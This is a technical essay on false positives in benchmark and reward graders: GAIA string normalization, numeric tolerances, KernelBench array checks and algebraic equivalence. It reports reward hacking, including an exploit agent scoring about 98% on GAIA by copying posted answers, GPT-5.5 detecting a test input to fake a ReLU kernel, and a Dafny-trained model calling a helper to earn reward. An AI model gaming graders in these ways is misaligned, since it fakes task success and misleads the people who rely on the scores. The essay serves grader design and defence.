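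The string branch is the weakest of the three. A comment in the code explains that it deletes whitespace so that "sea gull" matches "seagull", and deleting punctuation similarly joins "U.S.A." with "USA". The same rules allow these collisions:

- `5 MW` and `5 mW`, a megawatt figure and a milliwatt figure that differ by a factor of a billion.
- `2.5 km` and `25 km`, because the decimal point counts as punctuation.
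- `C`, `C++` and `C#`, which are three programming languages.
- `-5°C` and `5°C`, if the minus sign is an ordinary hyphen.

In the last case, the function removes the hyphen, which is in Python's list of punctuation, but not the longer minus sign used in typeset text. With the reference `-5°C`, it therefore accepts the wrong answer `5°C` and rejects the correct temperature if the model writes it with a typeset minus.

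Small changes to the reference can decide which branch runs. One of the paper's questions asks how far a product's butterfat content is above or below a standard, and the reference is `+4.6`. Python reads this as a number, so `-4.6` correctly fails. If the reference had been `+4.6%`, Python could not have converted it to a number. The string branch would then have reduced both `+4.6%` and `-4.6%` to `46`, and the wrong answer would have passed. The function also distinguishes `O+` from `O-` as list items, because the list branch keeps punctuation, but not when either is the whole answer.

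Many of these collisions happen only when the reference answer contains a unit or a symbol, and GAIA's prompt makes such references less common. It tells the model to write numbers without commas or units and strings without articles or abbreviations, unless the question specifies otherwise. Because the prompt is meant to keep articles out of answers, GAIA's scoring function does not remove them. In this respect it is stricter than much question-answering software, which deletes "a", "an" and "the". That deletion makes "the Louvre" match "Louvre", but combined with lower-casing it also makes the rock band The Who identical to the WHO.

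Other evaluation software has copied these rules. OpenJarvis' *gaia_exact* has the same three branches and adds a language model as a fallback. A fallback that runs only after the match fails can accept correct answers that the match missed, but it can't reject a wrong answer that the clean-up made identical to the correct one, because that answer has already passed.

### What the Berkeley score shows

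In April 2026, a UC Berkeley team led by the doctoral student Hao Wang published an audit of eight agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's exploit agent scored about 98% on GAIA without solving any tasks. Such an agent could use two weaknesses in GAIA. The answers are posted publicly, and the scoring function treats some different answers as identical. Buntz doesn't report how much each weakness contributed to the score, but the way each one works suggests that the posted answers account for nearly all of it.

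Mialon and colleagues released the answers to 166 of the questions and kept the other 300 private. An agent that looks up a released answer can submit it verbatim and pass even the strictest comparison. Collisions are of little use to an agent that doesn't know the answer. To exploit the collision between `O+` and `O-`, it must already know that the answer is a blood type and that the letter is O, and by then it has done most of the task. If it had no information, it would have to guess the normalized form, and deleting punctuation makes a lucky guess only slightly more likely.

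Collisions could help an agent hide copying. If it had looked up `seagull`, it could submit `Sea-Gull!` and pass, and a search for text identical to the reference would miss it. But the score would still come from the posted answer, so the 98% is strong evidence that scores on GAIA's public questions can't be trusted without a check for copying, and very weak evidence about the normalizer.

GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions, which they describe as no longer informative, and accept submissions only for the private test set. Teams that still use the public questions can search their agents' records for copying. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a paper on a commercial agent, searched every stored GAIA run for the addresses of the dataset's pages, the GAIA paper and other known copies of the questions. Such a search finds answers that an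 agent looked up, but not answers that a model memorized in training.

### Cleaning up by type of answer

The main repair is to decide what type of answer the question calls for and then delete only what can't carry meaning in that type:

| Answer type | Usually safe to delete | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | Spaces and a full stop at the ends, properly placed thousands commas | Minus sign, decimal point |
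| Quantity | The same | The unit, including its capitalization |
| Name | Capitalization, punctuation at the ends | Symbols inside the name, as in `C++` |
| Algebraic expression | Spaces around operators | Letters, operators, inequality signs |
| List | Spaces around separators | The separators |

GAIA's function partly does this, but it has to infer the type from the characters in the reference answer. Storing the type alongside the answer would be safer, because adding a percent sign to the reference would then not make the grader treat a number as a string.

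A grader should check units, not just delete them. If the question asks for an amount in dollars, `5` and `5 dollars` should both pass and `5 cents` should fail. The grader can store the expected unit and accept only answers with that unit or no unit. If the question doesn't fix the unit, the grader should convert between units, so that `5 feet` matches `60 inches`, and reject a bare `5`. It can treat a percent sign as an optional unit when the question asks for a percentage.

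A narrower clean-up will reject some correct answers, but probably fewer than one might expect, because some of the most useful clean-up is also among the safest. A grader can usually remove full stops and line breaks from the ends of an answer without changing its meaning. Changing the middle of an answer is riskier, because a full stop there may be a decimal point and a space may separate a whole number from a fraction.

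Designers can also state the parser's format assumptions in the task, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, but the instructions and the code must agree. GAIA's question about the astronaut White asks for commas as thousands separators in the number of minutes. A model that follows this instruction writes `White; 5,876`, which the function splits into three items. The reference has two items, so the answer fails.

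A designer can also look for collisions before releasing a grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Berkeley group, lists weak string matching among eight recurring flaws in benchmarks. Its checklist recommends testing normalizers on adversarial inputs that should not match and handling commas, currency symbols and units explicitly. For each reference answer, a script could remove the minus sign, move the decimal point, swap the unit, change the capitalization and join the items of a list, then flag any altered answer that still passes. A person would have to review the flags, because changing the capitalization is harmless in "Paris" but can turn "5 MW" (megawatts) into "5 mW" (milliwatts).

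Some answers remain ambiguous. `1,234` may be one number with a thousands separator, a list of the numbers 1 and 234, or, in much of Europe, the decimal 1.234. GAIA's function interprets the answer based on how the reference is written. If the reference is `1234`, the function treats `1,234` as one number and accepts it, along with `1,2,3,4`. If the reference is `1,234`, the function treats it as a list, so it accepts `1; 234` and rejects `1234`.

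Treating commas as thousands separators only before groups of three digits would stop a grader from reading `1,2,3,4` as `1234`, but `1,234` could still be a number or a list. A space after the comma suggests a list, but NVIDIA's code deletes spaces before it handles commas, so it can't use them to tell the two apart. If the task may call for either a number or a list, the reliable solution is to have the model answer in a structured format such as JSON, where `[1, 234]` and `1234` can't be confused.

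## Numeric tolerances that admit wrong numbers

Once a grader has converted both answers to numbers, it usually accepts any number within a tolerance of the reference answer. Some tolerance is necessary because computers store most decimals approximately. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, so `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false. The order of operations can also change the result. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Two correct programs can therefore return slightly different results, and an exact comparison would mark one of them wrong.

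### How software decides that two numbers are close

Python's function `math.isclose(a, b)` combines a relative tolerance *r* with an absolute tolerance *t*. It returns true if

$$|a - b| \le \max\big(r \cdot \max(|a|, |b|),\; t\big)$$

By default *r* is 10⁻⁹ and *t* is 0. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, has its own `isclose`, which returns true if

$$|a - b| \le t + r\,|b|$$

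NumPy's `allclose` applies this test to each pair of elements in two arrays, with defaults of *r* = 10⁻⁵ and *t* = 10⁻⁸, and returns true only if every pair passes. The machine-learning library PyTorch has an `allclose` that uses the same formula.

The two rules differ in which number sets the allowance. Python uses the larger of the two, while NumPy assumes that *b* is the reference. A grader that passes the arguments to NumPy in the wrong order lets the model's answer determine its own tolerance. With a reference of 2000 and a relative tolerance of 5%, the results are:

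| Rule | What sets the allowance | Whole numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| `math.isclose` | The larger number | 1900 to 2105 |
| NumPy, reference as *b* | The reference | 1900 to 2100 |
| NumPy, model's answer as *b* | The model's answer | 1905 to 2105 |

In *PEP 485*, the proposal that added `isclose` to Python, Barker (2015) grants that scaling the tolerance by the known value suits the question "is this result within x% of the known value?", which is what a grader checks. Barker chose the symmetric rule because it seemed least likely to surprise people. The choice hardly matters at small tolerances, since with *r* = 0.0001 the allowances differ by at most about one hundred-millionth of the answer.

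The absolute term can matter much more. Suppose a physics question asks for the charge of a proton in coulombs, and the reference is `1.6e-19`. NumPy's default *t* of 10⁻⁸ is far larger than the answer, so the grader accepts 0, the same charge with the wrong sign, and Planck's constant (`6.6e-34`). NumPy's documentation warns that this default is not appropriate for numbers much smaller than one.

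Python's default of zero has the opposite drawback, because if the reference is 0, it rejects any other number, including the 0.00000000000000012 that Python returns for the sine of π. Barker preferred this because programmers who see a test wrongly fail are prompted to choose a suitable tolerance, but they may not notice a test that wrongly passes.

### When an off-by-one answer passes

A relative tolerance accepts larger errors as the reference grows. For a positive whole-number reference *n*, an answer that is off by one passes when

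$$1 \le r\,n, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \frac{1}{r}$$

Similarly, an error of *k* passes once *n* reaches *k*/*r*. These are the thresholds for some common tolerances:

| Relative tolerance | Off-by-one answers pass from |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (Python's default) | 1,000,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ (NumPy's default) | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| 5% | 20 |

`math.isclose` multiplies the relative tolerance by the larger of the two numbers, so an answer that is one too large passes at a slightly smaller reference value than an answer that is one too small. At *r* = 10⁻⁴, an answer of 10,000 passes against a reference of 9,999.

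Xin observed this threshold in a grader that tries an exact text match, then a numeric match with *r* = 10⁻⁴, then algebra. The grader accepted all 206 off-by-one answers whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of those whose reference was smaller, which came to 16.0% of the 1,287 answers tested. Three other graders accepted none. The 16.0% depends on how many references in the test set were large. On a contest like the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, this grader would accept no off-by-one answers.

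Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems. A set of 14 elements has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets, of which 16,383 are non-empty. A model that mistakenly counts the empty set answers 16,384, and a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts it. ModelScope uses this tolerance in its grading module, so a model trained on that module's verdicts would get full reward for the mistake.

The way an answer is written can also change the tolerance. One version of `math_equal`, a comparison function that many projects have copied, allows a relative error of 10⁻⁴ when both answers are plain numbers but 10⁻³ when it evaluates an expression. If the reference is `1023`, the function rejects `1024` but accepts `2^{10}`, even though the two are equal.

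### Answers wrong by a factor of 100

The `math_equal` function also accepts numbers that are off by a factor of 100. It passes the model's answer if it is close to the reference number, that number divided by 100, or that number multiplied by 100. Some versions let users turn off this rescaling with the `include_percentage` setting, but rescaling is on by default. ModelScope's version always rescales.

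This lets 0.5 match 50%. ModelScope's clean-up deletes percent signs, so a reference of `50%` becomes 50, and without rescaling the grader would reject 0.5. But the function doesn't check whether the question involves a percentage. For any reference of 50, it accepts numbers in three ranges:

- about 0.49995 to 0.50005
- about 49.995 to 50.005
- about 4,999.5 to 5,000.5

Wrong answers are often off by a factor of 100. If a question asks for a length in metres and the model doesn't convert from centimetres, it answers 250 instead of 2.5 and passes. Confusing dollars with cents causes an error of the same size.

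A safer grader would rescale only when the question asks for a percentage or a probability, and would keep the percent sign to distinguish `0.5%` from `0.5`. The dataset would have to label these questions, and if the labels were incomplete, the grader would reject some correct answers that the present rule accepts.

### Five per cent of a year

Benchmarks for reading charts often allow an error of 5%, because a value read off an axis is an estimate. That tolerance is far too loose when the answer is a year. If the correct answer is 2000, the grader accepts anything from 1900 to 2100. A model that answered "2000" to every question about a year would pass whenever the reference answer was between 1905 and 2105, assuming the tolerance is 5% of the reference.

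Percentage tolerances work poorly for years because a year's numerical size depends on where the calendar starts. Temperatures have the same problem. A 5% tolerance allows an error of one degree at 20°C, but almost 15 degrees if the same temperature is written as about 293 kelvins. The grader's strictness therefore depends on the temperature scale the question uses.

Years should match exactly, unless the question asks for an estimate. The grader has to identify which answers are years, and guessing from the digits is risky. A rule that treats every whole number from 1000 to 2100 as a year would also require an exact match for a bar showing 1,850 tonnes, so it would reject a reasonable reading of 1,840.

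### When an array of zeros passes

Graders for numerical code often compare whole arrays. The best-studied example is *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a model must write a faster version of some PyTorch code. The model usually does this by writing *GPU kernels*, small programs that run one operation on a graphics processor. The benchmark runs both versions on five random inputs of a fixed size and, if the outputs match, measures the speedup. A kernel that skips the work and still passes can therefore appear extremely fast.

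METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) gives KernelBench's absolute tolerance as 0.01. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), which extends the approach to other hardware, follows earlier work in setting both the absolute and the relative tolerance to 0.01. According to Agarwal, Garg and Singhal's *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), KernelBench's current code sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers (fp32) but still uses 0.01 for the 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16.

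If every correct output lies within the tolerance of some constant *c*, an array filled with *c* passes. KernelBench's code gives the generated output to `allclose` as the second argument, so the kernel's own values set the relative allowance, which is zero for an array of zeros. Such an array therefore passes if every correct output *y* satisfies

$$|y| \le t$$

With both the relative and absolute tolerances at 0.01, an answer of all zeros passes if no correct output is larger than 0.01. The absolute tolerance causes this, since if it were 0, zeros would pass only if every correct output were zero.

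Agarwal and colleagues looked for such cases among the first 60 single-operation tasks and found four:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 10⁻⁴ (fp32) | Zeros pass at 10⁻² (bf16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.00000402 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.0000398 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. In this task each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct output is about 0.0000025, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the bf16 tolerance.

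Two incorrect softmax kernels passed in the team's own experiments. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs averaged about 0.001, which was hundreds of times too large but still within the tolerance of 0.01. It scored a 1.74-fold speedup, and for two days the team considered it their best result. It would have failed at the stricter fp32 tolerance. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup, which the team investigated only because that speed was physically impossible. An almost empty output like this could also pass at the fp32 tolerance, because an output of all zeros would.

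KernelBench's automatic check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for calls to existing libraries, and neither kernel made any. The model had not been trained on the benchmark's results, so training had not pushed it to exploit the tolerance. These kernels are good evidence that ordinary sampling can produce false positives of this kind, but two cases are too few to show how common such false positives are.

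More random inputs would not have helped. KernelBench justifies testing on five inputs by comparing the results with those from 100 inputs, using a sample of 100 generated kernels. Each kernel that ran and returned an array of the right shape either matched on every input or failed on every input. But both tests used the same tolerance, so a kernel that exploited it would have passed on all 100 inputs.

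#### Flaws that a stricter tolerance would not fix

METR removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks before using the benchmark, some because every output lay between −0.01 and 0.01. One of the others computed `mean(softmax(x))`, which is always 1 divided by the number of entries, so a program that returns this constant is correct. Another computed `relu(x-2)`, which subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero. Zhu and colleagues point out that uniform random inputs don't test this function properly. If the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so an array of zeros passes even an exact comparison.

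*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a deliberate exploit of a ReLU task whose test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that detected the test input from the array's properties and returned it unchanged. For any other array, the program ran a real ReLU kernel.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench overstates the correctness of generated kernels by 31%. They had a model look for flaws in sampled kernels and write tests that exposed them, then checked those tests by hand, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the tolerance either.

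### Lower precision as a shortcut

A kernel can also gain speed by calculating with fewer digits. Rounding an fp32 number to bf16 changes it by up to about 0.4%, and rounding it to fp16 by up to about 0.05%. KernelBench's original rule accepts both errors because its relative tolerance is 1%. The current fp32 rule allows an error of 0.0002 on a value of 1, but fp16 rounding can cause an error of almost 0.0005 on a value just above 1, so some elements of a large array will almost certainly exceed the limit.

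Benchmark designers disagree about whether lowering precision to gain speed is cheating. *MultiKernelBench* defends its large tolerance partly because it leaves room for optimizations that reduce precision. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents a policy that prohibited "downgrading precision to gain artificial speed". The answer should depend on whether the task permits lower precision. A user may be happy to trade accuracy for speed, but a benchmark should not compare a bf16 kernel with an fp32 baseline and attribute the whole speedup to better programming.

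One remedy is to give the baseline the same shortcut. According to the AI company Turing, *KernelBench-Verified* added a baseline in TF32, a faster format with about the precision of fp16, along with hidden input distributions. The best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than the baseline on average. Because both changes were made together, the drop doesn't show how much of the original speedup came from lower precision.

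Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, ran ten stricter tests on 2,638 machine-written kernels that another project's test system had already accepted. KernelBench's original tolerance accepted 93.7% of the kernels, a tightened one accepted 84.6%, and the stricter tests accepted only about 38%. Much of the gap between the last two figures is unrelated to tolerance. The most common fault, found in 868 kernels, was returning an ordinary number where the reference returned infinity or "not a number", the code for an undefined result.

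One fault they describe is a kernel that keeps a running total in fp16 where the reference uses fp32. Each addition is then rounded to fp16, and the error can grow with the length of the sum. The final output may still be within 1% of the reference on the benchmark's inputs, so the comparison can miss the shortcut.

### Choosing a tolerance for each problem

A single fixed tolerance has to work for problems that require very different levels of precision. A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ correctly accepts the "96.12" in Anthropic's example, which is off by about 0.005%, but it also accepts a count of 16,384 subsets when the correct count is 16,383.

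#### Whole numbers and stated precision

The simplest fix for whole-number answers is to compare them exactly. Python integers have no rounding error, so a counting problem needs no tolerance. A program that computes its answer in floating point may return 16383.000000001, which the grader can accept by using an absolute tolerance well below 1. Exact comparison rejects reasonable estimates when the reference is itself rounded, such as a population of 12,000, so the dataset must distinguish counts from approximations.

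Some graders round instead. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* sets Math-Verify to round decimals to six places by default. The tolerance then doesn't grow with the answer, but this setting would reject "96.12", and it rounds both 0.0000002 and 0.0000004 to zero. Rounding can also make two nearly equal numbers fail to match if they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

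If the question states a precision, the grader can use it to set the tolerance. For an answer to two decimal places, an absolute tolerance of 0.005 accepts the correctly rounded value when the reference has more digits. If the reference is already rounded, the two values should match exactly. The main drawback is the labor of recording the required precision for each problem and rewriting questions that don't state one.

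#### Tolerances based on rounding error

For numerical programs, designers can estimate how much rounding error a correct calculation should produce. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) raises each output's absolute tolerance, if necessary, to

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\ell}\;\max_i |y_i|$$

Here ε is the machine epsilon of the number format used for the sum (the gap between 1 and the next larger number it can represent), ℓ is typically the number of terms in each sum, and the last factor is the largest reference output. The formula uses a square root because rounding errors partly cancel. One KernelBench task adds 131,072 products for each output. In fp32, where ε is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the formula allows an error of about 0.004% of the largest output. Shah and Shrestha use a similar formula with an extra factor of 4.

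To test its tolerances, *HPCAgent-Bench* corrupted every kernel's output in 17 ways. The tolerances accepted a wrong output in at most 2.1% of cases in one group of tests and at most 7.0% in another. An additional check on the whole output lowered the second rate to at most 3.2%. However, long sums in low-precision formats can have an expected rounding error as large as the relative tolerance. When this happens, *HPCAgent-Bench* declares the configuration ungradeable for most formats instead of marking the kernel wrong.

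Designers can also set tolerances by measuring the error of kernels known to be correct. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) argues that benchmark tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times looser than the measured error. Shah and Shrestha describe a companion paper in which Sarkar set each tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the error in correct runs. The new tolerances caught 82.4% of planted bugs, up from 73.2%, but they also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, while the old ones had rejected none. The method requires correct runs for every operation.

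One of Sarkar's planted bugs omitted a factor of one half and so doubled every output. Each element's error is then as large as the correct value, just as it is when a kernel returns zero. Under KernelBench's rule, the doubled array passes whenever an array of zeros would. It also passes when the correct outputs are slightly too large for zeros to pass, because the rule adds a small allowance proportional to the doubled values.

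#### Checks that adjust to the size of the output

To catch nearly empty arrays, Agarwal and colleagues compare the total error with the total size of the correct output:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} < 0.02$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared elements. An array of zeros fails because its relative error is exactly 1, however small the correct outputs are. This check can miss a few badly wrong elements in a large array. If all the correct values were about equal, a kernel could set almost 0.04% of them to zero and pass. The team therefore also requires the largest single error to be less than 5% of the largest correct value, which catches those zeros. An error in an element that is much smaller than the largest one can still pass both checks.

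Some operations also have properties that a grader can test directly. Each row of a softmax output must add up to 1, and both faulty kernels failed this test badly. These tests take little compute, but they work only for operations with a known property and don't prove that the individual values are right.

Running a kernel twice can reveal other faults. Wafer, a company that works on GPU code, describes a softmax kernel that passed `allclose` at 0.001 while reading past the end of its assigned memory. The team now requires repeated runs to agree bit for bit. This check exposed the kernel because the stray data changed between runs, but it also rejects correct kernels that add numbers in an order that varies between runs. *HPCAgent-Bench* avoids that by allowing a difference based on expected rounding error.

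#### Tasks whose outputs vary

Finally, designers can change the test inputs so that no constant comes close to all the correct outputs. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, removed multiplications that shrank outputs almost to zero and reordered operations that had always produced the same result. It also enlarged many arrays to make speed measurements more reliable. Larger arrays can worsen the tolerance problem for softmax, because the same total of 1 is spread over more entries.

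This mistake is easy to repeat. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks for recommendation systems, the largest output in one of them was only 1.25 times the bf16 tolerance. After they increased the scale of the starting values, the lowest such ratio in the set was 38.9. Tasks like these are easy to repair because the designer can choose the scale. But a softmax over a very long row will usually have tiny outputs, and removing it would make the benchmark less realistic. It needs a check that adjusts to the size of the output.

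## Algebraic equivalence and answers that restate the question

A numeric tolerance doesn't help when the answer is a formula such as `x^2 + 1`, so many math graders use a *computer algebra system*, a program that manipulates symbols by the rules of algebra. In Python this is usually SymPy.

### Subtracting one answer from the other

Two expressions are equal if their difference is zero. Suppose the reference is `\sqrt{8}` and the model answers `2\sqrt{2}`. The grader works as follows:

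1. It parses each string into an expression, here the square root of 8 and the product of 2 and the square root of 2.
2. It subtracts one from the other, giving √8 − 2√2.
3. It simplifies the difference. Since 8 = 4 × 2, √8 equals 2√2, and the difference is 0.
4. It accepts the answer because the result is 0.

The same procedure applies to expressions with variables. In an example from SymPy's tutorial, subtracting `x^2 + 2x + 1` from `(x + 1)^2` leaves 0, while subtracting `x^2 - 2x + 1` leaves `4x`, so the second pair is unequal. A grader can also evaluate both answers and compare the numbers. For example, √8 and 2√2 both come to about 2.828427. If the answers contain variables, the grader must first substitute values for them.

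*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, accepts an answer only if its difference from the reference answer simplifies to 0, and rejects it if parsing fails or the calculation takes too long. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) tries this test last, after a text match and a numeric comparison, and stops it after five seconds because some outputs make simplification extremely slow.

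No program can make this test perfect. Danilov and Turuntaev (2016), in *Reliability of Checking an Answer Given by a Mathematical Expression*, cite Richardson's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression is zero once expressions may combine π, log 2, exponentials, sines and absolute values. Easier cases can fail too. The documentation of STACK, an assessment system for mathematics students, gives this one:

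$$\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}+10}-\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}-10}$$

The value is exactly 2, but according to STACK's *Equivalence answer tests*, its main test can't establish this.

A designer must therefore choose a verdict for answers the algebra system can't settle. Danilov and Turuntaev, who were grading students, thought that accepting all such answers would do less harm than rejecting them all, though they preferred to run a further test. Accepting them is much riskier when training a model, because the model could earn rewards by writing expressions too complicated for the system to settle.

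*CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weights coding model, uses a rule cascade as its reward, which accepts a math answer if either Math-Verify or a custom grader does. The custom grader rewrites both the model's answer and the reference answer in many ways and accepts if any form of one matches any form of the other, so a single faulty rewriting rule can let a wrong answer pass.

### When the grader does the calculation

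Equal value is not the same as an answered question. Asked for the sum of the integers from 1 to 100, a model could write

$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} k$$

The sum equals the reference, 5050. SymPy keeps the sum unevaluated when it builds the expression, but by default its `simplify` function evaluates any sums, integrals and limits in the expression. The difference becomes 5050 − 5050, so the answer passes even though the grader did the addition that the question asked the model to do.

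Whether this is a false positive depends on what the question asks for. As a statement about numbers the output is true. As an answer to "find the sum" it is worthless, and a teacher would give it no marks. Many other kinds of task have the same problem:

| Task | Reference | Output that restates the task |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate *x*² from 0 to 1 | `1/3` | `\int_0^1 x^2 dx` |
| Differentiate sin(cos *x*) | `-\sin x \cos(\cos x)` | `\frac{d}{dx} \sin(\cos x)` |
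| Factor 36 − 4*x*² | `4(3-x)(3+x)` | `36-4x^2` |
| Find the union of {1, 3} and {2, 4} | `{1,2,3,4}` | `{1,3} \cup {2,4}` |
| Solve 2*x* + 5 = 13 | `x = 4` | `2x + 5 = 13` |
| Solve *x*² − 3*x* + 2 < 0 | `1 < x < 2` | `x^2 - 3x + 2 < 0` |

The factoring task comes from *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024), a grading toolkit. The toolkit accepted a model's correct answer, `-4(x - 3)(x + 3)`, where two older graders had not. But an algebraic test that accepts this answer would also accept the unfactored `36-4x^2`, since all three expressions are equal. The documentation of Verifiers, a library for training models with reinforcement learning, has a similar example. The prompt is "Simplify.", the reference is `2(x + 3)`, and `2x + 6` earns the full reward of 1.0.

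Equations and inequalities pass only under some definitions of equivalence. STACK moves everything in each equation to one side and divides one result by the other. For the two equations in the table, this gives

$$\frac{2x - 8}{x - 4} = 2$$

Because the ratio is a plain number, the equations count as equivalent, and the unsolved one passes. STACK compares inequalities by converting each into the set of real numbers that satisfy it, so the unsolved quadratic inequality also matches its solution. STACK has a separate test for whether two systems of polynomial equations have the same solutions. According to its documentation, this test does not check whether the student "fully solved" the equations.

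Indefinite integrals are safer by accident. If the reference is `x^2 + C`, an answer that restates the integral of 2*x* fails because SymPy evaluates it to `x^2`, leaving a difference of −*C*. If the dataset stores the reference without the constant, the same answer passes.

Restating the question works only if the grader's software can finish the calculation in time. The Verifiers library, for example, gives no reward if the comparison exceeds a time limit, which is five seconds by default. Restating therefore helps most on problems that the software can solve and the model can't, such as a long but routine integral. If the model can also solve the problem easily, doing so earns the same reward.

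No published experiment appears to have measured a trained model restating questions to a symbolic math grader, though the rewards would allow it. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), for instance, gives a response 1.0 if the difference between its answer and the reference simplifies to 0, plus 0.1 for putting the answer in a box, and describes no check on the answer's form.

The closest measured case comes from programming. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets a formal specification. Some prompts included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model earned full reward by calling it instead of writing the algorithm. Its outputs also quickly became short and repetitive. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to give back what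 the prompt already contains when that earns reward. It is only indirect evidence about math graders, because the flaw in the Dafny task was in the specification and the prompt, not in a comparison with a reference answer.

### Deciding what counts as equal

An algebra system can subtract expressions, but it needs other rules for equations, intervals and sets. Each library makes its own choices about them.

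Math-Verify converts `x = 3` to 3, so both forms pass when the reference is 3. This is sensible if the question asks for `x`, but a grader that drops the variable without checking its name would also accept `y = 3`. Cruder parsing can lose the whole equation. Hugging Face found that its old leaderboard grader had parsed the plane equation `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0` as 0. If it parsed the references the same way, any two equations ending in `= 0` would have matched.

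Fateman (2012), in *Declarations*, a mailing-list thread about the algebra system Maxima, suggested testing whether two equations are equivalent by subtracting the sides of each and comparing the differences at random points. Macrakis (2012) objected in the same thread that `a = 1`, `200a = 200` and `(a-1)^201 = 0` all have the same solution but would fail this comparison. STACK's ratio test accepts the first two as equivalent but rejects the third, because it counts how many times a root is repeated. Wiris' *Mathematically equal*, the documentation of another assessment tool, describes a stricter rule that compares the left sides with each other and the right sides with each other. When the correct answer is `x = 4`, this rule rejects `2x + 5 = 13`, but it also rejects `4 = x`.

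The interval `(1, 2)` and the inequality `1 < x < 2` describe the same numbers. According to Wiris' *Intervals*, its software treats an interval as the equivalent inequality. But `(1, 2)` can also be a point in the plane, and the string alone doesn't show which was meant.

**Sets and lists.** The solutions of an equation can come in any order, so {2, 3} should match {3, 2}, but the order of coordinates matters. A grader that compares both as sets accepts the point `(3, 2)` when the reference is `(2, 3)`, and one that compares both as lists rejects correct solutions given in a different order. *MARIO Eval* uses separate types for the two. Graders also wrongly reject some structured answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* found that Math-Verify performed poorly on ranges in several separate pieces and on answers made up of several tuples.

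**Lost domain restrictions.** An example in MathWorks' documentation for MATLAB simplifies

$$\frac{x^2+5x+6}{x+2}$$

to *x* + 3. The two are equal except at *x* = −2, where the fraction is undefined. A teacher would usually accept either. But suppose a question asks for a function that is continuous everywhere and agrees with this fraction wherever the fraction is defined. The answer is *x* + 3, and a grader that simplifies the difference would also accept the original fraction, which is wrong at exactly the point the question is about. Assumptions about variables can have a similar effect. If a grader declares every variable positive, √(*x*²) becomes *x*, and `x` passes where the correct answer is `|x|`.

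### Why argument order matters in Math-Verify

Math-Verify's `verify` function takes the reference answer as its first argument and the model's answer as its second. In two situations, swapping them changes the verdict. The following table uses the examples in Hugging Face's documentation:

| Reference | Model's answer | Correct order | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(1,2)` | `1 < x < 2` | Rejects | Accepts |
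| `1 < x < 2` | `(1,2)` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `101` | `a+2z = 2z+a = 101` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `a+2z = 2z+a = 101` | `101` | Rejects | Accepts |

The library accepts an interval when the reference answer is an inequality, but it rejects an inequality when the reference answer is an interval. Hugging Face explains that a model asked to solve an inequality might otherwise learn to repeat it and receive the reward. To write an interval, the model has to find the endpoints. Users can allow both kinds of match with the setting `allow_set_relation_comp`.

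This defense checks the notation of an answer, not whether the model solved the problem, so it rejects a model that correctly solves *x*² − 3*x* + 2 < 0 and writes `1 < x < 2` when the reference is `(1,2)`. The number of correct answers it rejects depends on how many of a dataset's reference answers are intervals, so it could be large on a dataset about inequalities.

The rule for chains of equalities exists because models often write their last line of working, such as `a+2z = 2z+a = 101`, when the answer is 101. The library can't easily distinguish such a line from an answer that is meant to be an equation, so it uses the reference as a guide and relies on the reference already being in a clean form.

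Swapping the arguments therefore removes the protection against repeated inequalities and makes the grader reject correct answers that include a line of working. A developer could easily miss the mistake because most answers are plain numbers, for which the order rarely matters. CAMEL-AI's grader has a comment at this point in the code: "Order matters! reference_answer must be first argument".

### Equality at random points

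A grader can compare two answers without simplifying them by substituting random values for the variables and checking whether the results agree. One clear disagreement proves that the answers differ. Agreement doesn't prove that they are equal, but the evidence gets stronger with each new point where they agree. SymPy's `equals` method works partly this way. As *Equivalence test* (Smith and Durchholz, 2015) discusses, a nonzero difference settles the question, but after a zero difference the program must do more work to prove equality.

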